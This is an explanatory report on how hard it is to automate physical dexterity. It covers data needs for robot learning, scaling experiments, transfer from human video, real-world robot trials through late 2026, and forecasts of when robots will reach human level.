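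### Old skills and new ones

Erdil argues that how hard a skill is to automate depends on both how long ago it evolved and how much being better at it helped individuals survive and reproduce. Age alone isn't enough, because animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. Communicating unusually well is little use to an animal whose companions communicate badly. Seeing well and moving quickly help an animal even on its own, and both skills are old, so Erdil expects perception and movement to be the hardest to automate.

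He also suggests that such skills can be spotted by how little people differ in them, because long selection leaves little variation between individuals. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the average, which makes chess look hard and muscle control look easy. If Erdil is right, AI should first take over the tasks at which people with equal training differ most. In December 2024 he expected mathematics, AI research and software engineering to be among the early ones, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to come late.

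His list has held up well. In October 2026, OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch, but no robot could yet do a plumber's job.

Narayanan nevertheless rejects the paradox. He says nobody has tested it, which would require scoring a broad sample of tasks on how hard each is for people and for AI. The familiar examples are a biased sample. If there were 400 tasks, with 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, a task's difficulty for people wouldn't predict its difficulty for machines. But researchers have no reason to discuss noughts and crosses, which is easy for both, and little progress to report on predicting share prices, which is hard for both. If they leave out those two groups, the remaining 200 tasks all fit the paradox.

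This is a strong objection to the paradox as a general law. It is weaker against Erdil, who predicts from a skill's history and doesn't rely on a list of striking examples. Computer vision is a problem for both versions. Sight is useful and hundreds of millions of years old, and people used to cite it as a case of the paradox. Then, around 2012, neural networks became much better at recognising objects, more than a decade before AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics. Most of the ideas dated from the 1980s, but researchers had lacked the graphics chips to run them. Narayanan thinks a breakthrough in robotics could be just as sudden.

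He also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines in general. He distinguishes closed domains such as chess, which have fixed rules and instant feedback, from open ones such as law. Mathematics fits his account and Erdil's equally well. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system can try many arguments and keep the ones that work. Checking whether a robot has folded a shirt properly takes a real shirt, a few minutes and usually a person.

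More data will help only slowly if robots mainly lack evolution's algorithms, but if they mainly lack data and feedback, a company can buy both. The history of computer vision supports the second explanation, because networks that learned from millions of labelled pictures caught up within a few years with a skill as old as vision.

### What the genome has room for

Evolution could have stored motor skills in our genes, or only a good way of learning them. Erdil argues for the second from the size of the genome. At one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, a description of the brain's connections would fill about 100 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to

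$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 750 \text{ megabytes}$$

before compression. Erdil gives 400 megabytes, which would be right for about one bit per pair. The correction hardly affects his argument, since the brain's connections would still need about 130,000 times as much space as the genome offers. He concludes that genes can specify the brain's general layout, its learning rules and some instincts, and that a person has to learn the rest.

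The argument rules out a gene-by-gene list of connections, but the genome could still provide a very good start. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, with almost no practice. Useful controllers can also be small. *π0.7* describes a robot foundation model in which a part with 860 million parameters produces the movements. At one byte per parameter, that part would take up 860 megabytes, only slightly more than the genome. This comparison overstates the room for a controller, because the genome also has to specify the whole body, and people share a good deal of it with plants. Still, some of what looks like learning in a child may be inherited skill that appears as the body matures.

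If most of the brain's skill does come from learning, Erdil can estimate how much computation the learning takes. People live for about a billion seconds before the age of 32. At his figure of $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP/s for the brain, that is

$$10^9 \times (10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{16}) = 10^{23} \text{ to } 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

Cotra's smallest anchor, an estimate of $10^{24}$ FLOP for the brain's computation during childhood, falls in the middle of this range. The calculation leaves out whatever computation went into evolving the brain's learning rules, which a robot's developers have to find for themselves.

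For robots, the same billion seconds is more useful as a measure of experience. It is about 280,000 hours, and someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 185,000 of them. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours and can already do most manual tasks. Both waking totals overstate how much a person has practiced manual skills, because nobody spends every waking hour handling things.

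### A gap of 100,000 years

The best-known estimate of the data shortage comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025). Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest collection of teleoperation recordings held about one year of data, which a large team had gathered in under a year. At one year of data per year, collecting as much robot data would take about 100,000 years.

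Goldberg did not expect anyone to wait that long. His calculation assumes that robots need as much data as vision-language models, that only recordings with a robot's motor commands count, and that the pace of collection never rises. The third assumption was out of date within months. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours a week to its recordings of physical work, or about 59 years of data per year, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. The table keeps Goldberg's target but varies the pace of collection, counting a year of data as 8,760 hours.

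| How the data arrive | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year, as Goldberg assumed | 100,000 years |
| 10,000 hours a week | about 1,700 years |
| 10,000 hours a week at first, doubling every year | about 11 years |
| 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day | 12 years |
| 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day | just over 1 year |
| 100,000 people wearing cameras for 2,000 hours a year each | about 4 years |

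A large enough fleet would therefore close the gap quickly, but few customers will buy 10,000 general-purpose robots before the robots are useful. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages, or about one package every seven seconds. Hours of such similar work count for less than varied ones, because they are excellent practice at picking up parcels but of little use for learning a different task, such as peeling a carrot.

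If simulated data were as useful as real data, a thousand simulators, each running at a hundred times real speed, could close the gap in one year by producing 100,000 years of data. Goldberg says simulation works well for walking, flying and even backflips, but not for handling objects. Grip depends on friction and on tiny deformations where surfaces touch, which nobody can yet model accurately, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. If a simulated year were worth a thousandth of a real one, those simulators would take 1,000 years to close the gap. If the simulated friction is wrong, more training will reinforce the wrong grip.

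Goldberg put the total amount of video on YouTube at about 35,000 years. If a tenth of it showed hands at work clearly enough to learn from, that tenth would supply 3.5% of the target. He thought even that was optimistic, because software can't recover precise finger movements from ordinary 2D video, and he didn't expect this to change in the foreseeable future.

Goldberg's weakest assumption is his target for how much data a robot needs. An 18-year-old has been awake for 105,000 hours, which amounts to 12 years of continuous data, about 8,000 times less than that target. A robot that learned as efficiently as a teenager would already have enough data. Nobody knows how much less efficient today's robot models are, so the best guide to how much they need is how their performance changes as developers give them more.

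### What more data buys

Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025. Generalist trained copies of its GEN-0 model on different amounts of this data, gave each copy the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well it predicted the next movement. The error followed a power law,

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the amount of data in the first stage of training, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that depend on the task. Each tenfold increase in data divides the error by the same factor. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, ten times the data would cut the error by about a fifth, and halving the error would take about a thousand times the data. Progress of this kind is predictable but expensive.

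Success rates on real robots also rose, in tests where the evaluators didn't know which model they were watching. This matters because a model can predict movements well and still fail at a task. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, came from combining all the general data with more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves. Models with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

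By April 2026 the company had over half a million hours, and its next model needed only about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist's *GEN-1* gives these success rates:

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

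The increase from 19% to 64% is the better evidence that general experience helps, because it compares the same model with and without that experience. The increase to 99% came from roughly twice as much data together with new training methods, practice by trial and error, and changes to how the model runs, so the effect of the extra data can't be separated from the rest. Three tasks are also a small sample, and Generalist says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

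None of the half million hours came from robots. People wore inexpensive devices that recorded their hands as they worked, so Goldberg's second assumption doesn't apply. GEN-1 learned from nearly three times as many hours as a 32-year-old has been awake, but it still needed an hour of examples to learn to fold a box, which most adults can do after watching once. Part of the difference may be that a child feels what it touches, chooses what to try next and finds out at once whether it worked, while the model learns from recordings of other people's choices and their results.

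### Learning from videos of people

Video is cheaper still if it needs no special device on the hand. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a robot can learn from such video. People did chores while wearing a camera on the head and sometimes one on each wrist. Software tracked 17 points on each hand in three dimensions and converted them into the kind of movement a robot arm makes. The researchers treated the person as one more type of robot and trained Physical Intelligence's model on an equal mixture of these videos and robot recordings of a similar task. They then tested the model on something that only the videos had shown.

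| Task | Shown only in the videos | Hours of video | Score without videos | Score with videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new home | 3 | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 3 | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 5 | 57% | 78% |

Harvey summarised these results as a rough doubling. That is true of the two tasks in a new home, but the average over all four tasks rose from 42% to 66%, or about 1.6 times. In the egg task, the robot trained without the videos could handle eggs but put them in either carton more or less at random, so its ability to sort them came entirely from watching people.

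The videos helped only a model that had already been trained on varied robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained on none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the variety in the company's recordings. With none or a quarter, the videos didn't help. The gains became large at three-quarters and grew again when the training included other types of robot. Human and robot recordings formed separate clusters inside the models trained on less variety, but overlapped inside those trained on more. Human video therefore partly complements robot data, and a company can't simply use it as a replacement. The robot also had to learn when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone, because the software couldn't judge this from a human hand.

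Larger video collections have kept helping. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) used 20,854 hours of first-person video. As the data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the error in predicting hand movements fell by about the same amount with each doubling. Robots with 22-jointed hands also did better on five difficult tasks, such as rolling up a shirt. Training on the full collection raised their average success rate by 54% over a model without this training. After a short stage of training on matched human and robot recordings, a robot could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations.

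*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports a better-controlled test. Its developers kept the robot data and the number of training steps fixed and used 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 or 7,831 hours of human video. Success on four real tasks rose with each increase in video. With 20 attempts at each task, a five-percentage-point difference between one amount and the next could easily be chance, but a consistent rise across all five amounts is less likely to be.

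Neither experiment found a point at which more video stopped helping, but the results don't show what would happen with a hundred times as much. The straight-line trend in *EgoScale* has to bend eventually, because it would otherwise predict an error below zero. Generalist's power law flattens gradually. The two curves look almost alike over a twentyfold range, but their predictions differ greatly when extended another thousandfold.

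There is one report of a much bigger improvement. According to the product catalogue humanoid.guide, Generalist's GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, can perform a new task after seeing a video of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. If this is true of unfamiliar tasks in general, the data needed for each new task has fallen to almost nothing, but a catalogue entry is weak evidence for that.

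### Practice

People become skilled by practicing as well as watching. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes Recap, a method Physical Intelligence used to let its robots learn from their own attempts. The robot tries a task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second neural network learns to predict how many steps remain before success, with failure counted as a very large number of steps. Software then labels each stretch of movement good or bad, depending on whether it brought the robot closer to success than the network had predicted. The main model trains on all the movements and their labels. When the robot goes to work, the model is prompted to produce good movements, so it can learn from its mistakes without copying them.

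On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. The amount of practice was modest:

| Task | Attempts in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 | Over 90% success after one round; 50% more successes per hour after two |
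| Assembling boxes | 600 alone, 360 with human corrections | About 90% success at folding and labelling; twice as many successes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 | 97% success |

The time limit for a T-shirt was 200 seconds, so 600 attempts took at most 33 hours. The boxes took at most 320 hours. Physical Intelligence says hours or even minutes of practice can be enough for one particularly delicate step, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw.

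Unlike video, practice shows the robot the results of its own movements, made with its own gripper. Practice could also help robots overtake people, since one robot's experience can be copied to every other robot of the same type overnight. But people still had to judge the attempts, step in to correct some of them and set out the next crumpled shirt. Each of these models also practised only one kind of task, and if every task in a home took 33 hours, a robot would need a great many hours to learn them all.

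### New combinations of old skills

The amount of data a general robot needs depends mainly on whether it can combine skills. Suppose a home involves 20 kinds of action and 500 kinds of object. A robot that has to see every pairing of action and object must learn up to 10,000 pairings, while one that can combine them freely has to learn only the 520 actions and objects themselves.

Earlier robot models combined skills poorly. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes the first clear signs of improvement. The company asked a robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, without having collected any demonstrations of the task. The robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato. The company then trained a second model on the spoken instructions, and the robot could do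 the task alone. Nobody had to operate the robot's arms at any stage.

It is harder to say whether the task was really new. After a long search, the company found two recordings in its own data of a robot closing an air fryer, and some related ones in a public collection. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data they can't establish which tasks are truly unseen, and that the model may be remixing familiar pieces. They answer that remixing is exactly what they want. That is a fair reply if the goal is a useful robot, but a robot can only remix what is in its training data, and nobody has measured how different from that data a task can be before remixing fails.

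The model also carried skills over to a different robot body. The company had recorded laundry folding on small, light arms and none on a pair of large industrial ones. With the large arms, the model folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation but had never folded a shirt with those arms, managed 80.6%. The model didn't just repeat what it had seen. People using the small arms usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while the model lowered the large gripper straight down, which suited it better. (The operators would presumably have improved with practice, so the comparison is with a skilled person's first attempts.)

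Two experiments suggest why it worked. In one, Ai and colleagues removed a fifth of the training data, and the model did much worse at new tasks when they removed the most varied fifth than when they removed a random fifth. In the other, they trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of their laundry recordings. Models trained without labels could get worse as sloppier recordings were added, but models trained with labels for each recording's speed and quality kept improving. Such labels make failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations useful for training, so more data is usable than it seemed.

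Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. Robots therefore failed at least twice as often on new work, which they would regularly face in a home.

### The price of each step towards generality

Holson, who set the 15 chores, estimates that each step of generalisation requires about ten times as much data. Physical Intelligence's robot needed about eight hours of recordings to turn a sock inside out. If the next steps were any sock, any sock in any home, any garment, and any soft object, they would take about 80, 800, 8,000 and 80,000 hours by Holson's rule.

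Generalist could collect 80,000 hours of data in eight weeks at its 2025 pace, so the rule is no obstacle if different tasks can share the data for the steps that need the most. If each of 1,000 tasks needed its own 80,000 hours, the total would be 80 million hours, or about 9,000 years of continuous recording. The results with π0.7 suggest that tasks can share data, since varied data improved performance on tasks that nobody had recorded, but they don't show how much can be shared.

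None of the scaling experiments tests Holson's rule, because they keep the test the same and change the amount of data. A test of the rule would fix the success rate, say at 90%, and measure how much data a model needs to reach it on one sock, then on unfamiliar socks, and then in unfamiliar homes. If the requirement rose about tenfold each time, across several tasks and models from different companies, Holson would be right. If the multiple shrank as models gained general experience, he would be too pessimistic. Kareer's experiment hints that the multiple may shrink, because three hours of video doubled a robot's success at tidying a dresser in a new home. But that only raised its success rate to 50%, and the video came from the same home used for the test. Outside laboratories may soon be able to test the rule properly, since Physical Intelligence began offering a test service in October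 2026 that lets other developers train its models on data from their own robots.

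## What robots could do by late 2026

At the start of 2026, few robots could do in an unfamiliar room what they did in the laboratory. Rivière and Denain documented this in their February assessment of 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, they chose one of five grades based on evidence about the best robot of any shape, including its reliability, speed, cost and transfer.

| Grade | What robots have shown | Industry | Home | Navigation |
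|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | – |
| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills, under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish | – |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills, fairly reliably, in controlled places | Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | – |
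| Pilot deployment | Real work within a limited area or role | – | – | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work with proven economic value | Pick and place varied items | – | Manoeuvre underwater |

All 11 industrial and household tasks involve handling objects, and only warehouse picking had reached production. The grades are strict because the tasks have strict requirements. Small-object insertion, for example, requires a key the robot never trained with, so it stayed at "significant limits" even after Physical Intelligence's robot had unlocked a door.

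Their findings on five of the tasks show how uneven robots were:

| Task | Reliability | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Over 99% | Close to a person's | Thousands of kinds of object, in a place designed for the robot |
| Folding laundry | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | About 5 times slower for towels, at least 10 times for jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
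| Tidying a bedroom | Often fails at the first try | Slow; some videos run at up to 10 times normal speed | New homes and new objects |
| Cooking | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | None shown |
| Assembling furniture | Only fragments shown | Not reported | None shown |

The best furniture robot held planks in position while a person drove the screws, and the last plank had special handles. The best cooking robot fried meat, but people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

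The best evidence of sustained work came from laundry. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. Rivière and Denain put its speed at about 60% of a person's, but the robot averaged one napkin every 100 seconds, so this assumes a person needs a full minute per napkin. DYNA's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed the quality check.

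### Where the setting does the work

Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where people control the setting or where small errors do no harm. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without trouble, but a hand reaching for a glass can't. Underwater vehicles and delivery robots can also tolerate small errors. Warehouse robots need more precision, but their owners can arrange the shelves, containers and lighting to suit them. Household robots need that precision too, but people can't arrange a home to suit them in the same way.

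They name transfer as the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations showed a robot trained for one task in one place. Such training is good enough for many factories but not for a home.

More humanlike robots don't get higher grades. Vulcan, which has no legs, and the underwater vehicles, which have no hands, do commercial work, while humanoids appear mostly in demonstrations. This is only weak evidence that human features are unnecessary, because engineers gave the robots with simple bodies simple jobs.

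### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested transfer on a much larger scale. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco Bay and sent in its Figure 03 humanoid with a new model, Helix 2.5. *Figure租了30套房*, a Chinese news report from 腾讯科技, describes the rules. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold a towel and place it in a basket. An attempt failed if the robot left any part of the task unfinished or if a person stepped in even once for safety. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the robot's task training had not included these toys, towels or bedding, though the robot had learned the three chores elsewhere.

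The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 blind trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Chance could shift that result by about five percentage points either way. The success rate was 9% for a version with the same hardware and chore training that had not first learned from Index, Figure's collection of recorded human behaviour. Figure also reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much task data, did as well in the 30 new homes as the earlier Helix 02 did at a single site where Figure had collected its training data.

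This is direct evidence on the bottleneck that Rivière and Denain identified. Robots can do learned chores in new homes, and broad experience of human behaviour accounted for most of the improvement. Both versions had the same body, so the hands and senses can't explain the rise from 9% to 56%. But the company chose the homes and chores, and it tested only three chores, a small part of housework.

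All-or-nothing scoring also makes a robot look worse than it is at each step. Suppose it puts away each toy 96% of the time and gets no second chance. It then clears 14 toys in

$$0.96^{14} \approx 0.56$$

or 56% of attempts. The real success rate per toy may be different, since Figure's 56% is an average over all three chores and the robot can pick up a toy it has dropped. The owner, however, still finds toys on the floor nearly half the time.

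### A light bulb and a box of brackets

Google DeepMind has published success rates for finer work by a humanoid called Apollo, running the model the company released in July 2026 (Humanoid.guide, *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*). Apollo had simpler hands for the three pick-up tests and the 22-jointed SharpaWave hands for the rest.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
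| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Pick up objects from a shelf | 76% |
| Pick up objects from a table | 68% |
| Pick up objects from the floor | 46% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Handle a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |

The two bulb results are the most informative. The same hand unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time, so it can grip and turn glass well enough. Screwing a bulb in also requires lining up the thread, which people do largely by feel, sometimes turning the bulb backwards until it drops into place. The difference between the two results probably comes from touch or fine positioning rather than strength or too few joints. The legs and trunk seem a likelier cause than the hands for the difference between the shelf and the floor, because a humanoid has to squat and lean without falling to reach the floor. A head camera also sees the floor from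 farther away, which may contribute.

In November, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5. The company tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The success rate rose by 30 to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. If the baseline was the July model and the gains are relative, the new model would screw in a bulb between 47% and 72% of the time, still less reliably than an adult. On its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company claims "human-level dexterity" with 22-jointed hands but gives no test results.

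The model also ran in two Mercedes-Benz factories, at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. On working production lines, an Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while a second model tracked the job's progress. The reported success rate was 96%, but the company has not said how many attempts the robot made, how long it worked or whether it kept up with the line.

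If the 96% counts single brackets, the robot would fill a ten-bracket container without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time. By the toy calculation above, it might be no more reliable per object than Figure's robot was in strangers' living rooms, even though the factory was easier, with one kind of job and known parts.

### Language models at the controls

The biggest surprise of the autumn was that large language models, which were not built mainly for robots, can control a robot by writing and running code, looking at the camera images and trying again.

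*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

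GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and walking to a goal. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks, which included pouring water, watering plants and moving a box to a shelf. All the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

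A simulation leaves out much of what makes manual work hard. It only approximates friction and contact, which was Goldberg's objection to simulated training data. Gears don't wear, motors don't overheat, and falls cause no damage. Most of these omissions make a task easier, so a score of 61 probably overstates how well the same model would do with a real G1. Cloth may be an exception, because a poorly simulated garment can be harder to hold than a real one.

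Tests on real robots show lower scores but fast progress. The robotics company XDOF has models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks and repeats each task 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was also the first model in this test to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by other models.

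On harder tasks, language models are still slow and expensive. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best model completes a tenth of the hardest tasks in a benchmark run on real robots. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, so a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12. Three minutes of work by a person paid $20 an hour costs $1. Playground, which evaluates robot models for developers, also tracks five older benchmarks. The share of their tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and to 43% in the next three months.

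Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！* reports that in RoboColiseum, a simulated contest, four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at tasks like opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One of the language models recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until someone told it to use the handles.

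The researchers also removed some of the information given to a language model. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average task took 58 minutes instead of 33. This feedback serves much the same purpose as proprioception. Without a record of its earlier attempts, the model put a block into a box in only two of four layouts, compared with all four when it had the record. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same mistake. The samples were small, but the increase in task time was large enough to suggest that a robot is hard to control without some knowledge of where its limbs are.

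### From one good video to paid work

A video can show that a robot did something once. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the result as astonishingly good, but it was the fifth version. Longer videos are better evidence but can still be selective. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of the robot at work in the rented homes. Showing all 420 trials in that time would allow only 34 seconds for each, so the video probably leaves out many.

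Controlled trials also count the failures, but few are long enough to establish the reliability that employers expect. If a robot succeeds every time in $n$ attempts, its true success rate could still be below 99% unless

$$0.99^n < 0.05$$

which requires about 300 attempts without a failure (at the usual 95% confidence). XDOF's 30 attempts per task are plenty for telling 20% from 40%, but even a perfect score would leave a failure rate of nearly 10% possible.

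Pilots put robots in real, messy workplaces, often with people ready to help. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for over six months, in eight-hour shifts, and reported that many unusual situations needed teleoperation. The Mercedes-Benz trial counts as a pilot at most, since Google DeepMind describes it as a proof of concept.

Paid work is the strongest evidence of what robots can do, and so far it is narrow. Besides DYNA's towels and Amazon's Vulcan, Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Agility's humanoid Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes for the logistics company GXO by April 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker* (2026). The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug in connectors on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle, and claims 99%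 reliability at human speed. Each of these robots does one kind of job in a place its employer controls.

By this standard, the results since February have changed few of the 14 grades. There is now much better evidence of transfer for tidying and laundry, but a robot that fails 44% of the time in new homes isn't ready for customers, so their grade is still "validated in lab". For taking out the rubbish, Apollo can now tie the bag, a skill that was missing in February, but it succeeds in only 44% of attempts. The first hint that robots could learn to cook without demonstrations came when Physical Intelligence talked its robot through using an air fryer, which is still far from cooking a meal.

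The grade for package sorting looks too low. Rivière and Denain knew of no real-world use of a robot that turns and spreads varied packages as a human sorter does. But Ambi Robotics' machines had already sorted over 100 million parcels in workplaces built around them, which would ordinarily count as production. A humanoid that takes a human sorter's place is at the pilot stage if the work with brackets at Mercedes-Benz counts as a similar job.

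### What robots still can't do

The table lists abilities that robots had not shown, or had shown only unreliably, by late 2026. The last column is an inference from how robots fail.

| Ability | Closest result | Bodily part it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key in a pocket by feel | None | Touch |
| Route cables inside a cramped PC case | Plugging connectors into open ports | Touch and a slimmer hand |
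| Start a screw thread reliably | Light bulb, 36% in July 2026 | Touch or fine positioning |
| Pick things up from the floor reliably | 46% in July 2026 | Legs, trunk and balance |
| Assemble unfamiliar furniture | Placing planks while a person drives the screws | Mostly the brain: planning and tool use |
| Cook a whole meal from a new recipe | Single steps, such as frying or making a sandwich | The brain: planning and timing |
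| Clean a whole kitchen | Separate robots load dishes, wipe counters and put things away | The brain, for combining skills |
| Work in a home for months unattended | Cleaning shifts on campuses, with remote help | Durable hands, self-repair and recovery from mistakes |

Touch and the brain each appear three times in the list. Touch appears only for tasks where the hand or the object hides the point of contact, and the brain for tasks whose separate steps robots can often do already. Nothing in the list points clearly to muscle, hormones or the number of sensors in the skin.

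Developers could check these guesses by having a skilled operator remotely control the same robot on the task it failed. If the operator succeeds, the body is good enough and the controller is at fault. The body is probably good enough for most tasks that robots learn by teleoperation, because an operator had to complete them with that body to make the recordings. An operator who feels nothing through the robot's fingers would probably do no better than the robot at finding a key in a pocket, and that failure would be evidence that the hand is inadequate.

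## Forecasts of human-level robots

As of late 2026, robots fold towels for paying clients and complete a simple chore in an unfamiliar home about half the time. People who follow robotics look at much the same evidence, but their forecasts for human-level robots differ by decades.

Brooks (2026), one of the most sceptical forecasters, predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of robots in real use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He has also said that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. In his 2025 essay, he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual jobs as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades.

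Holson, who works with Brooks, used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. After a robot did most of his 15 chores within months, he told Scientific American that he now thinks they are "at least six" years away.

Company heads have named earlier dates. Elon Musk planned for Tesla to use its own humanoids by 2025 and to mass-produce them for other companies from 2026, according to a forecaster writing on the forecasting site Metaculus in September 2024. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March 2025 that factories would be using humanoids widely in less than five years. Wang Xingxing, who founded the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has predicted a breakthrough in two to ten years, which is too vague to score.

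In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. This is a much more demanding event, because it would take machines that mine, build and repair everything the AI depends on. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

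Metaculus also has forecasts for particular feats. In June 2026, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* gave a date of August 2030. In December, Metaculus forecasters expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house unaided in August 2032. An older forecast, from *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), gave July 2041 for a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy. Fewer than 20 people had answered each question, so a few people changing their minds could move these dates by years. More people have contributed to *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, which is about a robot that learns from video and costs under $20,000, and to the US employment forecasts in the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*.

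| Who | When made | Event | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2024 | Tesla mass-produces humanoids for other companies | From 2026 | Company plan |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A robot that learns from video costs under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 | Falling prices and progress in learning |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | A robot on sale builds a PC alone | August 2030 | Standard parts help; millimetre precision is hard |
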